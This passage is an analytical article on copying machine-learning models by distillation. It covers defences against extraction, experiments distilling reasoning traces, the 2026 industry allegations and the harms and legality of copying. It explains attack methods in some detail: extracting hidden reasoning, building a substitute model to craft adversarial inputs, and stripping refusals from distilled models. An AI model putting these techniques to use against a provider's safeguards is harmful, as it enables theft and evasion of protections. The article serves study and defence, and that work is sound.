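The measure of difference is the squared Fréchet distance. With a single feature, this is

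(μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the training images, and μ′ and σ′ are those for the account. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the training photographs of wrens. One query with a value of 2 is nothing unusual. But if an account's last 16 "wrens" have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. Sixteen real wrens would almost never average 2, because the standard error of their mean is only 1/√16 = 0.25.

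Real customers may also photograph the same birds with a different camera or against another background. To avoid flagging them, the detector first moves each image's features partway towards the average for the predicted classes. The whole check takes less than 5 milliseconds per query and needs no examples of attacks.

Mei and colleagues tested the defence against Knockoff Nets with posteriors and against the hard-label attack by Sanyal and colleagues:

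| Victim's task | Victim, without and with D-ADD | Knockoff Nets student, without and with D-ADD | Hard-label student, without and with D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.25%, 98.97% | 97.2%, 10.2% | 98.0%, 12.7% |
| Clothing | 90.51%, 90.51% | 48.7%, 10.0% | 73.8%, 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.27%, 94.27% | 87.1%, 12.4% | 89.0%, 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.53%, 74.16% | 49.3%, 3.2% | 68.7%, 2.9% |
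| 17 flowers | 88.75%, 88.75% | 82.4%, 6.9% | 67.1%, 5.6% |

The students did barely better than guessing, while the owner lost at most 0.37 points of accuracy. The text gives the worst case as less than 0.1%, which the table contradicts. Hard labels don't help the attacker here, because the label itself is random.

These results depend on the favourable assumption that honest queries resemble the training data more than the attacker's do. Mei and colleagues leave out attackers with enough suitable images, arguing that such attackers could train a comparable model some other way. That argument is reasonable for everyday objects but not for tasks that need expert labels. In their own tests, a CIFAR-10 student trained on the victim's answers to only 5,000 suitable images reached 70.5% without a defence, and D-ADD would be unlikely to refuse those queries.

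Attackers can also weaken detection by account by dividing their queries among several accounts, which doesn't help them against a defence that alters every answer. Mei and colleagues argue that escaping D-ADD would take thousands of accounts, but they assume that Knockoff Nets needs 6 million queries. The original attack used 60,000, and their own CIFAR tests used 50,000. More generally, attackers who know about a defence can adapt to it, so results against attackers who don't adapt give an upper estimate of its protection.

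*MISLEADER* (2025) also answers suspicious queries differently from ordinary ones. According to *Let Them Steal*, its ensemble of distilled models responds inconsistently when extraction seems likely but stays accurate for honest customers. A defence like this still has to tell the two kinds of query apart.

### Proving that a model is a copy

If prevention fails, the owner may still be able to show that a competitor's model is a copy. One way is to plant a watermark, an unusual response that an independently trained model would be unlikely to share. Owners have long done this by training their networks to give a strange answer to a few secret inputs. A student may not learn these answers, because the attacker is unlikely to send the secret inputs.

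Szyller and colleagues therefore put the watermark in the answers. As Mazeika and colleagues describe it, the interface returns a wrong label for a small share of queries, and the student learns these errors. The owner later sends the same inputs to a suspect model. Suppose there are ten classes, the owner chose the false labels at random, and the suspect repeats 15 of 20 false labels. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 10 chance of giving each false label, the probability of at least 15 matches is about 1 in 100 billion.

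The weakness is that the attacker has every watermarked input, because all of them are in the transfer set. Honest customers also receive a few wrong answers.

Gradient redirection could remove the first problem. The owner chooses a secret image and a label for it, then sets the target direction so that each altered answer pushes the student towards giving the image that label. The attacker never has to send the secret image. Mazeika and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with one secret image per student and three repetitions. The students gave the chosen label an abnormally high probability. But the owner could read the student's weights and updated the target after every training step, which no real owner could do. Such a watermark is therefore possible in principle, but a practical version would have to use a surrogate for the student.

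Dataset inference, proposed by Maini, Yaghini and Papernot in 2021, tests for copying without planted errors. A network tends to separate its training images from other classes by a wider margin than it does new images, and a student can inherit part of this difference. The owner compares the suspect model's margins on private training images with its margins on similar images that the victim never trained on. If the margins are clearly wider on the private images, the suspect has probably learned from them, directly or through the victim.

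This evidence concerns the training data and does not show how a model was copied. A competitor's model trained on some of the same photographs, perhaps bought from the same supplier, could show the same difference even if the competitor had never queried the victim. The owner therefore also has to establish that nobody else had the images.

Wu and colleagues point out that proof of copying is also limited because the owner can act only after the theft and needs access to the suspect model, at least through its answers. The owner can test a copy if a competitor sells its predictions, but not if an attacker uses it in private, for example to prepare inputs that fool the victim model.

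## Language models: training a student on generated text

An attacker can copy a language model in the same way as an image classifier, except that the victim answers with text instead of class probabilities. This affects what the student learns from each answer, what the attacker has to collect and how to judge the copy's quality.

### From one posterior to hundreds of sampled tokens

A language model is a classifier that runs over and over. It reads the text so far and computes a posterior over a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words and often number 100,000 or more. It then draws one token at random from that posterior, adds it to the text and starts again. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

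p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The victim computes a full posterior at each of the T steps, but the customer usually sees only the tokens drawn. Some services also return the probabilities of a few likely tokens. An answer of 500 tokens therefore gives the attacker 500 hard labels, each for a different input, because the input at each step includes all the tokens before it. The student trains to make the recorded tokens probable, so its loss for one answer is

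−Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the student's posterior.

These labels can teach more than an image classifier's. A classifier with the posterior (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for wren, finch and robin returns "wren" every time. A language model that continues the sentence "The bird is a" with the same probabilities writes "wren" in 70% of its answers, "finch" in 20% and "robin" in 10%. Suppose the student already has these probabilities right. The gradient on its logits is its posterior minus the label, so it depends on the token drawn:

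| Token drawn | How often | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| wren | 70% | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| finch | 20% | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |
| robin | 10% | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) |

When a student is trained on tokens sampled from the victim, the average gradient with respect to its logits is q − p, where q is the student's distribution over the next token and p is the victim's. Training on the full posterior gives the same gradient. If the student already matches the victim, the average is zero and the student stays where it is. Sampled text is thus a noisy version of the posteriors, and more text reduces the noise. This no longer holds if the service always returns the most probable token, because the text then shows only the victim's top choice at each step, like the labels from a classifier that returns only its top class.

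The attacker rarely sees two tokens sampled from the same context, because two answers to the same prompt soon diverge. The student therefore has to estimate the victim's next-token probabilities by averaging over similar contexts. But text is convenient to train on because the student and the victim can use different tokenizers.

The transfer set now consists of prompts and answers, and the choice of prompts determines which of the victim's abilities appear in it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, lists three things another model can learn from: a model's answers, its reasoning, and its judgments about which answers are better. An attacker can train the student without having it imitate the victim's text by using these judgments as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student writes its own answers, the victim grades them, and training makes the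 highly rated ones more likely.

Fidelity is harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. In the bird example, two answers from the same victim name the same bird with a probability of only 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. A perfect copy would therefore match the victim's word about half the time, and would almost never reproduce a long answer exactly. Measuring accuracy requires questions with correct answers, but no single test set covers everything a chatbot does, such as writing code, summarising contracts and giving advice. A student could reach 0.95x on school mathematics and 0.5x on law, and neither figure would describe its relative accuracy overall.

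### BERT classifiers and the first imitations of ChatGPT

Early attacks on language models resembled attacks on image classifiers. BERT is a Google model trained on large amounts of text to fill in missing words, and engineers can adapt it to a new task with fairly little labelled data. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) attacked BERT models adapted to several tasks. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, another predicted whether one sentence follows from another, and a third answered questions by marking a passage in a paragraph. These victims returned probabilities over a few labels or over positions in the paragraph.

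The attacker sent either text from Wikipedia or random strings of words, and trained another BERT on the answers. To make a question, the attacker put a word such as "what" in front of some random words from the paragraph. The students did surprisingly well:

| Victim's task | Victim | Student, Wikipedia text | Student, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.1% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Does the sentence follow? | 85.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% |
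| Questions (overlap with the correct answer) | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |

The queries cost a few hundred dollars at most. Krishna and colleagues argue that the attack became feasible only because victim and student both start from pretrained models. Similarly, shared ImageNet weights probably explain much of the success in copying the bird classifier with photographs of kitchens.

Success with BERT didn't settle whether an attacker could copy a chatbot, whose outputs are far more varied than a few labels. When ChatGPT became popular, many developers fine-tuned small open models on its answers, meaning that they trained already-trained models further on this data. They often claimed to have come close to the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150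 million tokens of imitation data.

Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless the transfer set contained many examples of the same task. They had learned to write fluent, well-organised answers in ChatGPT's confident tone, but their facts were often wrong, which raters can easily miss if they don't check.

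One experiment separates broad imitation from narrow imitation. It uses Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google:

| Model with 13 billion parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before imitation | 20% |
| After training on ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of prompts | 15% |
| After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27% |
| (ChatGPT) | 31% |

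Broad imitation made the model worse at this task. Narrow imitation raised the score from 20 to 27, closing 64% of the gap to the victim's 31. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting with a larger model helped more than adding imitation data, and concluded that developers should work on better base models instead of copying proprietary ones.

Even the 2023 results showed that imitation could copy more than style. A student could gain a specific ability from suitable prompts, but training on a general mixture of conversations didn't turn a weak model into a strong one.

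### Why reasoning traces make good training data

Since then, many language models have begun to write a reasoning trace before their final answer. A student can learn much more from the trace than from the answer alone. If the victim answers "What is 17 × 24?" with only "408", the student has to learn to get from the question to the number in one step. If the victim first writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then adds the two, every step is easy to predict from the one before, and the student can also use the method on other numbers.

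Reasoning traces for hard problems include wrong turns and corrections that a polished answer leaves out. A student trained on these traces can learn when to give up on an approach and how to check its work.

The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated the effect with its own models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples from its much larger reasoning model, R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples solved 47.0%. This was ordinary distillation, since DeepSeek owned the teacher, but it shows how much ability text alone can transfer to a good base model.

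Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, and its score on the same 30 problems rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. They chose the 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, which is one more problem solved, and training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7%. These differences are uncertain because the test has only 30 problems. The most likely explanation for the large overall gain is that the base model had already learned most of the mathematics, and fine-tuning on the traces trained it to apply that mathematics in long reasoning.

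These results don't contradict the 2023 warning, because the later base models were much stronger, the traces contained the steps as well as the answers, and the tests covered the kind of task the students were trained on.

Even when a student improves, the teacher may not be the reason. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a more advanced Chinese model. The students became better at financial reasoning, but a model trained on its own outputs reached the same score as one trained on DeepSeek's. The self-trained model resembles a baseline that never queries the victim, which studies of attacks on image classifiers usually lack. The study comes from CTGT, a company that markets its own finance models, so an independent repetition would be useful.

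In the same study, DeepSeek's model censored its answers to questions about sensitive Chinese topics, scoring 45 points higher for censorship on these than on matched control questions. The students' censorship scores stayed at the level of the untouched base model. Training on a teacher's outputs in one field therefore need not pass on how it behaves in another.

### Summaries against exact traces

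Many companies hide their models' full reasoning and show customers only a summary. In the study of November 2026, OpenAI tested how much this withholds from a student. The teacher was a model of the class of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, working on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Both versions of the student started from the same pretrained model:

1. One version trained on what a customer normally sees, which is the final responses, the summaries of the reasoning and the exchanges with software tools.
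2. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces.
3. After this fine-tuning, OpenAI tested both versions on cyber tasks.
4. Both then went through a light round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and took the tests again.

ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. SEC-bench Pro also tests cyber ability. The inference budget limits how much the student may write while working on a task. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, gives the scores for the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

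| Test | Stage | Visible outputs | Exact traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | after fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
| ExploitBench | after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | after fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

The student trained on exact traces scored higher in all four comparisons. After fine-tuning alone, the difference on SEC-bench Pro was very large because the other student could hardly do the tasks. The transfer set contained defensive work and ExploitBench tests attacks, so the results also support OpenAI's concern that a student can learn skills with offensive uses from harmless-looking outputs.

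Reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained only on visible outputs by 12.3 points on ExploitBench and 29.1 on SEC-bench Pro, much more than the exact traces had added after fine-tuning. That student then beat the one that had exact traces but no reinforcement learning, by 26.2% to 20.3% on ExploitBench and 30.6% to 13.3% on SEC-bench Pro. An attacker who can do this extra training can make up for much of what the summaries leave out, although combining exact traces with reinforcement learning still gives a better result.

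The advantage also depends on the token budget. With only about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on visible outputs scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6% for the student trained on exact traces. A plausible reason is that a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and runs out of tokens before it finishes.

News reports differ on the extent of the advantage. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that it persisted at "higher inference budgets" after the reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student with exact traces led only at the highest budget tested. If OKDIARIO is right, the case for hiding the traces depends on attackers being able to spend heavily every time they use the copy, as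 those trying to break into valuable systems may well be able to do.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyber abilities. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that protecting the traces prevents the transfer. The comparison measures only what exact traces add to visible outputs. Measuring what the student learned from the visible outputs would require the untrained student's scores. OpenAI ran the study on its own model, and the result favours its policy of hiding the reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI plans further tests with other students and training procedures.

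### Text designed to be poor training data

An owner who wants to show the model's reasoning can instead try to make it less useful for training a student. This is the same idea as altering posteriors, except that the owner changes which tokens the customer receives. The owner has more freedom to alter text than a label such as a bird's name, because many different wordings lead to the same correct answer.

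*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes the posterior just before the model draws each token. Let pₖ be the victim's probability for token k, and let Δₖ be a score for how much a student would be harmed by training on that token. The model draws from

p̃ₖ = pₖ exp(λΔₖ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(λΔⱼ)

where λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and scores of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. With λ = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.29, 0.62 and 0.09, so the model now usually writes the second token. The first would have been more useful to a student. Tokens that the victim considers almost impossible stay very unlikely unless their scores are large, which helps to keep the text sensible.

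To find the scores, the owner uses a proxy, a model that stands in for the unknown student. If ℓ is the proxy's loss on some test problems, and qₖ its probability for token k, one small training step on token k changes ℓ in proportion to

∇ℓ · ∇ ln qₖ

where both gradients are with respect to the proxy's weights θ. This is the same calculation as in gradient redirection, the defence by Mazeika and colleagues, with ∇ℓ as the target direction. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require 100,000 gradients at every step, which is hopeless. But the inner product is also the rate at which ln qₖ changes when the weights move along ∇ℓ. The owner can therefore estimate it from two versions of the proxy:

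Δₖ ≈ [ln qₖ(θ + ε∇ℓ) − ln qₖ(θ)] / ε

Here ε is a small number. The owner computes ∇ℓ once, stores the shifted copy and runs both versions on the text so far. Each run gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the defence needs two extra forward passes per generated token and no new gradients.

Later work pursues the same aim with other methods. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) modifies the teacher's reasoning traces to make them less useful for training and to embed a watermark. *Protecting the Trace*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), criticises existing methods for lacking a theoretical basis and for needing either heavy fine-tuning or a proxy student. The objection about proxy students applies to antidistillation sampling, because the quality of its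 scores depends on how closely the proxy resembles the real student.

More seriously, researchers often test these defences against students that don't adapt to them. *The Distillation Game* lets the student give more weight to the most valuable examples in its transfer set. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, such students recovered substantially more of the victim's ability than the usual tests suggested, even against the best available defences. The paper's own defence combines the victim with a proxy student during text generation and needs much less computation than those defences, which performed only slightly better against students that adapted.

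A defence that alters the generated text is harder to undo than one that alters the posterior, because the attacker never sees the tokens the victim would have generated without it. But the attacker can still filter and reweight the text, and *The Distillation Game* concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

### The allegations of 2026

Attacks on commercial language models became a public dispute in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its model Claude to improve their own. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account. It described three separate campaigns:

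| Accused company | Exchanges | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use and coordination of tools |

Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence" based on request metadata and other technical evidence, in some cases supported by partners who had seen the same activity. It noticed MiniMax's alleged campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic says that when it launched a new model of its own, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the attribution is right, the switch is good evidence that MiniMax wanted the newest model's abilities, but outsiders cannot check the attribution without Anthropic's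 records.

OpenAI wrote to the US Congress the same month about what it considered an attempt by DeepSeek to distil American models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that Google, unlike the other two companies, did not identify those responsible.

In a September report, Anthropic attributed seven campaigns to labs based in China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort that began in the first week of July to extract hidden reasoning. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI attributed a central part of this effort to people linked to Moonshot.

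In October, Anthropic alleged that a fourth company, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had tried to distil Claude's abilities while developing its model GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

All these claims come from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic also uses the February allegations to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it had long supported. These interests don't make the claims false, and the victim is usually the only party that can see the traffic. An account's behaviour can at most show who sent the queries and what they asked for, not what the sender later did with the answers.

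### What the number of exchanges can show

Whether sixteen million exchanges are enough to copy a model depends on what they contain. An exchange may be a grade of a few tokens, a short answer or a long stretch of programming. If the average were 2,000 tokens, the alleged DeepSeek campaign would have produced 300 million tokens and the MiniMax campaign 26 billion. Both totals would be ten times smaller if the average were 200 tokens, and ten times larger if it were 20,000.

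The experiments with reasoning traces show that the number of examples is a poor guide to how much a student learns. In *s1*, a thousand well-chosen examples helped the student almost as much as the whole pool of 59,000. So 150,000 exchanges could be more than enough to teach a specific skill, but they could also have almost no effect on a company that already has a strong model and its own reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the student's ability depends partly on the number of outputs and partly on the computing power used for training, which an exchange count leaves out.

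Attempted extractions don't always succeed. In the campaign that OpenAI described in September, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, but 日本時事新聞 points out that this is the number of attempts.

Anthropic nevertheless claims that the accused companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. CNAS similarly argues that distillation is one way Chinese developers can follow even more closely behind, but the counts do not establish either claim.

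Others are more doubtful about the size of the effect. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter analysis of Anthropic's post, describes the benefits as "very jagged". Data from the leading model can greatly improve a company's model in a field where the company lacks a full training process of its own, and help it catch up faster. But most distillation is the more mundane work of cleaning up and refining existing data, which several companies' models can do. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, treats the attacks as a real problem but considers it unclear how much ability they transfer.

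The sceptics' argument has the same structure as the case for treating an image classifier as a source of labels. If a Chinese company could have got similar data from an open model, its own model or paid experts, querying Claude saved it some time and money, but its model could have gained the ability without Claude. Yu and colleagues found that self-distillation worked as well as a stronger teacher, which makes this argument believable for some tasks. But most of the alleged exchanges targeted agentic coding, where a model works through a long series of steps with software tools, and good examples of that may be much harder to find elsewhere.

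Measuring how much an accused company's model gained from distillation would require comparing it with a version trained without the victim's answers, and only that company could train one. The finished model's test scores can't replace this comparison because they also reflect the company's own data, computing power and research.

### How much the providers' safeguards achieve

Both companies say new safeguards have made the attacks much less productive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites "early evidence" that the amount of data harvested has fallen by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning. The Straits Times report quotes Anthropic as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, and that the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

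OpenAI's figures measure something else, the success rate of simulated attacks. Six attacking models tried to obtain the hidden reasoning and adapted to the victim's responses, with only the information that an outside user would have:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
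| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The two columns differ in both the model and its safeguards, so the table can't show how much of the fall is due to the safeguards alone. The companies' percentages aren't comparable either. A success rate falls if attempts fail more often, even if attackers respond by making more attempts, whereas the amount of harvested data can fall because attackers give up or lose their accounts. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable.

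The total number of usable traces matters most to an attacker. At a success rate of 0.2%, a million attempts would yield 2,000, twice as many examples as the student in *s1* needed. This example is pessimistic for the owner, because *s1* used carefully selected traces and a million attempts would probably attract attention long before the end. But it shows that leakage can be harmful even when the success rate is very low. Anthropic's measure is closer to what matters, but a company can count only the extraction it recognises. If attackers switch to a method it doesn't detect, the measured amount falls while the real amount may not.

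The companies made all of these measurements on their own systems. The closest outside evidence concerns OpenAI's earlier safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Xint bypassed them to recover hidden reasoning, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October, before releasing GPT-6.2. Xint did not report training a student on what it recovered. Outside testers of the November safeguards would need to repeat OpenAI's attacks and invent new ones. To learn whether any leaked output helps someone copy the model, they would then have to train a student on it.

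These defences also affect honest customers. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic asked some developers to change how their software works and that it charges for requests it blocks. With OpenAI's new models, software that edits the earlier part of a conversation can cause the system to discard the reasoning that followed. The model then has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI's document doesn't say how often its safeguards block legitimate requests, so nobody outside the company can compare how much the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% harmed customers with how much it hindered attackers.

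## The harm done and whether the law calls it theft

Defenses against copying that slow down honest customers are justified only if copying does real damage. Owners mostly complain about lost money. Security researchers have studied how an attacker can use a copy to prepare further attacks. In the debate about language models, people also worry that a copy may keep the original's abilities without its safeguards.

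### The owner's lost investment

A competitor who trains on the victim's answers avoids part of the cost of building a model and can charge less for the result. In the earlier example of the eye-disease classifier, labels that cost the owner $68,000 would cost the attacker $8.50 in queries. The owner loses the sales the competitor takes and the revenue it gives up if it has to cut prices. It doesn't lose the $68,000, because the classifier still works and earns money. The size of the loss can't be estimated from the attacks on image classifiers, because the researchers never sold their copies.

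The claims about language models are much bigger. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes growing concern at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that imitations could undercut them on price and draw away customers. For *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) interviewed Pat Harrigan, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, who believes other countries can stay within six to 12 months of American companies while spending 5 to 10% as much. The article gives no source for the percentage.

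Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that say they are the victims. He testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation has helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites his testimony alongside a measurement by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that models with public weights trailed closed models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. The institute did not compare copies with their originals, so distillation need not be the reason the gap narrowed.

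Just Security's article *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions against the Chinese companies but concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one company's work. It also notes that the debate had until then relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. The US government has since made its own accusations, including a September 2026 advisory from three security agencies about six Chinese companies. These accusations support the claim that the campaigns happened, but they don't measure what the owners lost.

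### Using the copy to fool the original

The evidence for this harm is experimental and about ten years old. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained students for one purpose, to find inputs that would make the victim give a wrong answer. Their attacker sees only hard labels and starts with very few images:

1. The attacker collects, for example, ten pictures of each handwritten digit, and the victim labels them.
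2. The attacker trains a student on the labels.
3. For each picture, the attacker computes how the student's score for the victim's label changes with each pixel, then makes a new picture by moving every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises this score.
4. The victim labels the new pictures, and the attacker returns to the second step with the enlarged set.

If x is the picture and s the student's score for the label, the new picture is

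x + λ · sign(∂s/∂x)

When λ = 0.1, three pixels with values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 and slopes 1.3, −0.4 and 0.1 become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. Each round doubles the set, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

The attacker then uses the finished student to alter ordinary pictures. The alteration is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

where L is the student's loss for the correct label. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that makes the student more wrong.

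Papernot and colleagues tried this on digit classifiers hosted by three companies, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Host | Victim's accuracy on ordinary digits | Starting pictures | Altered digits that fooled the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | 150 from a public test set | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 94.97% | 100 drawn on a laptop trackpad | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | 100 from a public test set | 96.19% |
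| Google | 92% | 100 from a public test set | 88.94% |

A student can do harm even if it would be useless as a competing product. The students of the MetaMind victim were poor copies, with 81.20% accuracy when started from test pictures and 67.00% when started from the hand-drawn digits. The attacks on Amazon and Google took 800 queries each.

Papernot and colleagues conclude that a student's accuracy has no strong correlation with its ability to fool the victim. They base this on three students of a traffic-sign classifier, where the one with 60.12% accuracy fooled the victim about as often as the two with 71.42%. But their results for nine students of a digit classifier show a correlation of about 0.88, or about 0.81 without the one student that had the victim's architecture. The most accurate of the nine (82.81%) fooled the victim with 75.74% of the altered images, and the least accurate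 (68.99%) with 47.03%. Accuracy does seem to help, although an attacker can succeed with a fairly inaccurate student.

Against a victim on the researchers' own computer, the success rate was 85.22% with ε = 0.5 and 22.35% with ε = 0.25. The owner can reduce the rate by training the victim on altered pictures. When Papernot and colleagues did this with ε = 0.3, attacks with ε = 0.3 succeeded 1.31% of the time. When they trained with ε = 0.15 instead, the same attacks succeeded 38.54% of the time.

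The researchers uploaded a public set of digits and had each company's service train a classifier on it. The victims were therefore models in the researchers' own accounts, and the results don't show that anyone broke into a commercial product. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in this experiment existed for customers to train with their own data, unlike Google's ready-made image classifier. An attacker also doesn't always need to query the victim. Papernot and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on separately collected data for the same task produced inputs that often fooled the target. Copying helps an attacker most when no such data is available.

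### Abilities without safeguards

Developers train their language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, warns that a distilled model may inherit the original model's capabilities but not these guardrails, and that a foreign government could use those capabilities for military purposes. Maldonado gives no experiment to support this warning. The Just Security article that reports Meserole's testimony also says that safeguards don't reliably carry over to distilled models.

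A student could plausibly fail to learn the victim's refusals, because it learns from its transfer set. If the attacker asks only about programming, that set will contain many examples of good code and almost no refusals. The attacker can also delete any refusals before training.

Two experiments from the previous section support parts of the argument. OpenAI's student models learned skills from defensive work that also helped in tests of attacks, and the student models of Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla didn't pick up the censorship of their Chinese teacher model. But censorship isn't the same as refusing to help with a weapon, and the students in the second study were American models that had already been trained.

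To demonstrate the harm, researchers would have to send the same dangerous requests to the teacher and to the student before and after distillation. Without testing the student before distillation, they couldn't tell whether distillation removed any safeguards or the student's developer never added them. In the second case, the student gained its ability from the teacher's answers, but its developer chose not to make it refuse.

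Even if a student copied the victim's refusals perfectly, they would offer little protection once the student's developer released its weights. Just Security notes that anyone can cheaply fine-tune the refusals out of a model with public weights.

### Whether copying is theft

Theft ordinarily means taking something so that its owner no longer has it. The owner of a copied model still has the model, can still sell its answers and may not notice the copying. The usual reply is that the owner has lost their position as the only seller, which may be what made the investment worthwhile. The law already protects some information on this basis, since a company can win a trade secret case while still having the secret.

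Distillation is also a normal engineering method. Maldonado, who wants Congress to pass a law against large-scale copying, calls distillation a standard tool and asks lawmakers to regulate harmful conduct instead of the technique. According to The Straits Times, AI companies tolerate distillation for training smaller, less advanced systems. These legitimate uses are a reason not to ban the method, but they are a weak defense for someone who uses it on a model whose owner has refused permission.

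Many distillers have paid for what they used. Aishwarya Tiwari, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a competitor who buys access, keeps valid accounts, stays within the rate limits and still extracts what makes the other company's model valuable. A provider can reply that the customer bought answers under certain conditions, and the major providers' terms forbid customers to train competing systems on them. But a customer who breaks those conditions would usually face a claim for breach of contract, and few people would call that stealing. "Stealing" fits better when the customer invents identities to get access that the owner has refused to sell, although "fraud" would be more exact.

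The complaining companies also face accusations. Johnson points out that media organisations, artists and other creators are suing American AI companies for allegedly training models on their work without permission or payment. In one of these cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court in California held that training on legitimately obtained books was fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A distiller could argue that answers it paid for are also legitimately obtained.

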